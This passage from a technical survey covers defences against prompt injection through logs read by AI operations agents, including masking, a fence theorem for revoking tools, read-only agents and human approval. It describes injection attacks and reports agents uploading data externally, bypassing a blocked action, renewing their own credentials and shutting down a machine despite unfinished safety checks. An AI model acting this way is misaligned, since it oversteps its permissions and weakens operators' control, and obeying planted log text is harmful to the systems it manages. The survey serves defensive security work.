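
If the search misses a field, text in that field reaches the agent unchanged. The perfect result doesn't measure how likely this is, because the attacks used the same search to find inputs. Some records also have too little structure for a template to capture. AIOpsShield handled every tainted record in the three applications Pasquini and colleagues tested, but they warn that other applications may produce records it can't fully clean. AIOpsShield also doesn't protect against an attacker who can poison the agent's other sources or install a malicious tool.

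An attacker can still influence a masked log by causing errors. A flood of requests for missing pages looks much the same when labels replace the masked text, and it might lead the agent to restart a healthy server. As with fixed error codes, the attacker can choose which messages appear but can't write new ones.

Many tasks don't meet the third condition. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* tested a milder measure, which removes the punctuation that can make an attacker's text look like a separate record. Fewer attacks succeeded, but the models became much less useful, because legitimate web addresses and file paths contain the same punctuation.

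A system can also store the text separately instead of discarding it. *Agent-Native Telemetry* (2026) proposes a main record that contains only values of fixed types, such as numbers and status codes. Error descriptions and other free text go into separate storage. The main record keeps a digest of each text, a short code that stops matching if someone changes the text. An agent can start its diagnosis from the typed values and fetch the text only if it needs to. Once it fetches the text, only delimiters and trust labels protect it, and the paper describes these as a mitigation, not a guarantee.

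This arrangement can also save money. Shah and Kathrotia recommend storing identifiers, hashes and labels with pointers, because logging the full content of long agent runs is expensive.

### Keeping the attacker's text as evidence

Masking is a poor fit for security analysis, where the outsider's text is often the evidence. A web request that attempts SQL injection differs from a mistyped address only in what the address contains. If the two addresses are replaced with "URL#31" and "URL#32", an assistant can't tell which is an attack. Pasquini and colleagues expect their attack to work against AI-driven security centres too, but their defence would remove much of what those centres analyse. The prompt and output restrictions in *Poisoning the Watchtower* keep more of the evidence, but they stopped only some attacks.

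*Agentic Cloud Decoys* separates the fields of each record by who supplied them. The cloud provider sets the time, source address, access key, account, storage area, action and error code, while the client supplies the object key and user agent. The system groups events into sessions using four of the provider's fields, so an intruder can't change the grouping by crafting a file name.

For the client's fields, the paper recommends four precautions:

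- Shorten and escape the text when the record arrives.
- Let the software that links related events compare only salted hashes. These are codes computed from the text and an added random value, so the software can match two identical names without reading them.
- Put the text in a marked part of the prompt, and tell the model that this part is data.
- Escape the text again in the finished report, so that it can't change the report's layout.

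The paper also proposes a test in which researchers plant instructions in object keys and user agents. They would separately measure whether the planted string appears word for word in the report, whether the model acts on it, and whether it triggers an unintended tool call. The string should appear in the report, because "suppressing evidence is its own failure". The string shows what the intruder wanted the assistant to do, and that the intruder expected an AI system to read the log. An assistant that deleted all client text would do perfectly on the other two measures while hiding this evidence from the analyst, a failure that a single attack success rate would miss.

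Two of the paper's recommendations conflict, because shortening a string on arrival may remove text that the report should quote. Storing the full original separately would solve this. Quoting the string also passes it to the report's readers, so an AI agent that reads the report needs the same protection as one that reads the log.

There are no results for these precautions yet. The prototype implements only the grouping by provider fields, and none of its ten test scenarios contained an injection.

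When a model has to read the original text, a filter can at least catch encoded instructions. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) tested a filter for security logs on a small model with 14 billion parameters. The model alone caught 13.3% of instructions encoded in base64, but it caught all of them with an added check whose prompt mentioned encoded text. Looking for encoded text doesn't help when the instructions are in plain English with a believable cover story.

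### Removing tools before the agent reads

A system can also let the agent read everything but take away the tools that an injection could misuse. Dongol proves that removing these tools early enough can prevent leaks.

The proof compares the real agent with an imaginary reference agent. Both follow the same plan, and the same monitor (software that allows or refuses each tool call) supervises them, but the reference agent never obeys outside text. Suppose an attacker sends the same text in two runs that differ only in a secret, such as an account number. If the attacker observes different results, they can tell the two secrets apart, and that pair of secrets counts as a leak. The real agent is "relatively secure" if

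Leaks(real agent) ⊆ Leaks(reference agent)

when both start with the same memory and trusted inputs. In other words, an injection must not let the attacker distinguish any secrets that they couldn't also distinguish by sending some text to the reference agent.

This definition permits disclosures that the user intended. Suppose an assistant sends its user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An injected instruction to send the calendar gives the attacker only what a meeting request would have. An injection that also makes the assistant send a password reset code is a leak, because the reference agent would never send the code.

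The defence is called a fence. When the agent first reads untrusted content, the monitor permanently revokes every tool that an injection could call. If the agent then obeys an injected instruction, the monitor silently refuses the call, while a reference agent used for comparison waits at that step. All other steps are the same for both agents, so the attacker receives the same messages in the same order from each. The injection therefore leaks nothing extra.

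The timing is important, as Dongol shows with an agent that reads an email and can send messages.

| Order of steps | What an injection in the email can send |
|---|---|
| Read the email, read a secret, revoke the sending tool | The secret, before the tool is gone |
| Read the email, revoke the sending tool, read a secret | Private data already in the agent's memory |
| Revoke the sending tool, read the email | Nothing |

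A system should revoke an agent's tools no later than the agent's first read of untrusted text, because the model may follow instructions in that text as soon as they enter its context. For an operations agent, that first read is usually the first log it opens. Revoking the tools only after the agent detects something suspicious is too late.

Giving the tools back is also risky. An operations agent handles one incident after another, so it would need its tools back for each. In one of Dongol's examples, a new daily report restores the sending tool while an old email is still in the model's context, and the model then follows the email's instructions. The monitor should restore tools only in a fresh session that keeps nothing derived from untrusted content.

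Saved notes can break this rule. Dongol models a reported attack in which a web page planted an instruction in ChatGPT's long-term memory, and ChatGPT loaded it in every later conversation. The fence works here only if the monitor treats loading the memory as another untrusted read. An operations agent that keeps notes on past incidents needs the same precaution.

### What the fence theorem doesn't cover

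The theorem holds regardless of how well the model resists injections, but it depends on several assumptions about the system around the model. Every tool call and every untrusted read must pass through the monitor. Each injected instruction must cause at most one call, and only to a tool that the fence revokes. The model must not use a secret or the monitor's responses to decide when to obey an injected instruction. The attacker may see the contents and order of messages but not their timing.

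The theorem also requires the agent to complete its plan before it reads anything untrusted. It therefore doesn't directly apply to agents that choose each step as they go, such as the ReAct agents in the AIOpsDoom tests. These include some of the agents most exposed to poisoned logs.

The theorem covers only leaks. If an agent downgrades a server to a version with a known security hole, it has done serious damage without sending the attacker any data. Revoking the agent's repair tools would stop it from making the downgrade itself, but it could still recommend the downgrade to someone else.

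A strict fence also stops an operations agent from fixing the faults it diagnoses, because the agent has to read the logs before it can choose a repair. This loss doesn't affect whether the agent meets the security definition, since the reference agent loses the same tools. By that definition, even a monitor that refuses every call is secure, so Dongol says that a team has to check separately whether the agent can still complete its tasks.

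Finally, the theorem assumes that attackers can't see refusals, but many monitors write refusals to a log or return an error message. Even a bare refusal can reveal a private setting, and one that quotes the blocked request can reveal much more. Dongol shows that if a hijacked quarantined model copies private notes into a reply and the monitor blocks it, an attacker who can read the quoted request still receives the notes. The OpenAI log viewer leaked data in a similar way, by loading an image from an answer that the product had refused to show.

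Hiding the refusal messages may not be enough, so a team also has to consider what the allowed calls reveal. Suppose a monitor lets the agent fetch a newsletter but no other web page. An attacker injects an instruction to fetch the newsletter if a secret digit is 0 and a forbidden page otherwise. If the attacker can see whether the newsletter request went out, they learn whether the digit is 0 without reading any refusal.

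### Read-only agents

The simplest way to avoid the timing problem is to give the agent only read-only tools, which *LogJack* recommends for debugging agents. If an agent can only read logs and resource configurations, a planted command can't make it widen permissions or run the attacker's program.

AWS's DevOps Agent comes close to this design. Its built-in tools can't change a customer's resources, although they can open tickets and support cases. The agent enforces its own limits even if the customer gives its account broader permissions. Customers can weaken the protection by connecting their own tools, which may be able to make changes.

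AWS names logs as a possible source of injections and makes customers responsible for ensuring that connected data sources contain trusted data. A company with a public website can't ensure that, because any visitor who causes an error may be able to put text in its logs. It would have to mask the fields that visitors can write to or accept that the agent will sometimes read an attacker's text.

A read-only agent can still recommend a repair that an attacker has suggested, and in the AIOpsDoom tests that recommendation alone counted as a successful attack. The advice could then go into a ticket, where an engineer or a more privileged agent might follow it.

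An agent can also leak data while trying to read it. Microsoft describes an early problem with its Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. The agent had to interpret a screenshot but had no tool for reading images, so it uploaded the screenshot to a free text-recognition service on the public internet. The screenshot was a test image and nobody was attacking the agent, but an injection could exploit the same ability to upload data. Microsoft now blocks all of the agent's outgoing connections except those Microsoft has specifically allowed.

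### Separating the agent that reads from the one that acts

A company that wants automatic repairs can let one component read the telemetry and another carry out the repairs. Each security agent in *PocketAgents* (2026) has a manifest that lists what it may observe and which actions it may request. The agent reads the telemetry and writes a report, which separate software validates before any action follows. A planted log line could still lead the agent to a false conclusion, but the manifest limits the possible damage. The tests excluded prompt injection, so this benefit is inferred from the design rather than measured.

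The separation is much weaker if the second component is a language model that reads the first one's report. A repair suggested by an attacker can pass through the report, just as an injection can pass through a quarantined model's summary. The second model should therefore choose an action from a short list and a target from the company's inventory, such as "restart" and "payment service". Ordinary software can then check both choices and carry out the action.

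With that restriction, an attacker can't make the system install software from a new source, because the list has no such action. They might still cause an unnecessary restart, or even get their downgrade if the list includes returning to an older version, as engineers would probably want. The team has to consider what each action could do at the wrong moment, and a person has to handle faults that need an unlisted repair.

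### Checking proposed commands

An agent that writes its own commands can handle more kinds of faults, but a person or program has to check them. *LogJack* proposes software that sorts the commands by risk. It would run reads automatically, hold changes for a person's approval, and block shell commands and changes to access permissions.

This check doesn't depend on detecting the injection or knowing where a command came from. The same rules could also catch the dangerous commands that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote on its own in the *LogJack* tests. *LogJack* predicts that the policy would prevent most of its attacks but doesn't test this. It reports only that checking commands "partially succeeds", without giving a success rate.

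Blocking shell commands also prevents many useful repairs, and an agent may find a way around the block. Microsoft found that an action it had blocked in one tool was still possible through another route that skipped the check. In an earlier incident, the agent's GitHub access token expired, so it read its own source code to learn how the login process worked, asked a researcher to complete a new login, and saved the new tokens.

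Microsoft responded by moving the controls out of the agent's reach. The agent's commands run in a separate virtual machine that contains no real credentials. When a command needs to log in to a service, it sends a placeholder, which software outside the machine replaces with a short-lived credential. Each placeholder works once, for one operation at one destination. An injected command therefore can't steal the credential, though it might still misuse an operation that the system allows.

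A command's wording often doesn't show whether it is safe. For example, shutting down a machine is routine if it is an idle test machine but not if it is a critical server. Microsoft's agent once had to complete five safety checks before shutting down a machine. The logging service became unavailable after the third check, and the agent shut the machine down anyway because the situation resembled an earlier case.

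Microsoft is building an independent guard that considers an operation, its target and the evidence for the operation. Low-risk actions with current, corroborated evidence would go ahead, and the rest would wait for a person. Poisoned logs make the evidence hard to judge, because an attacker can cause a burst of errors and plant the explanation for it. The guard would be safer if it relied on evidence that outsiders can't write, such as a direct test of the server.

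### Human approval

Microsoft hasn't finished the guard, so for now a person must approve every change its agent proposes, and the system blocks deletions entirely. This is safer than letting the agent act alone, but it gives up much of the benefit of automation. Microsoft writes that if every meaningful action needs approval, the person is "still operating the system one click at a time".

People also have to approve an exact action, not just the use of a tool. In an example from Dongol, a user approves a reply, and the monitor then allows the next message, whatever it says. An injected instruction sends private data before the reply goes out, which uses up the approval, so the monitor refuses the user's own reply. If the approval covers only the exact reply, the injection can send nothing else. An attacker who can measure timing may still learn whether the private data matched the reply,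 because a match makes the reply go out one step early. For an operations agent, a person would approve a particular command on a particular machine, not a general request to "fix the web server".

An exact command can still be harmful. Agents add true details, such as the web server's version in the SocialNet attack, and Pasquini and colleagues warn that these help a planted repair get past both human reviewers and models that check the agent's work. A reviewer who checks the version and finds it correct could trust the diagnosis more, even though the version doesn't show what caused the errors. Without tests on human reviewers, it isn't clear how many planted repairs approval would stop.

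Reviewers could judge a proposed repair better if they could see where it came from. The approval page could show the original log record next to the proposed command and highlight the fields that outsiders can write to. A reviewer who saw that the recommended software source appeared only in a "username" would have good reason to refuse.

Software could also run the agent a second time on masked logs. If the agent no longer proposes the same repair, the proposal may have depended on an outsider's words. Dongol mentions a similar system, AttriGuard, which replays the agent with weakened versions of what it read and blocks any tool call that doesn't recur. This approach requires an extra run, and it would sometimes block a good repair, either because the agent needed the hidden text or because it happened to choose a different solution the second time.
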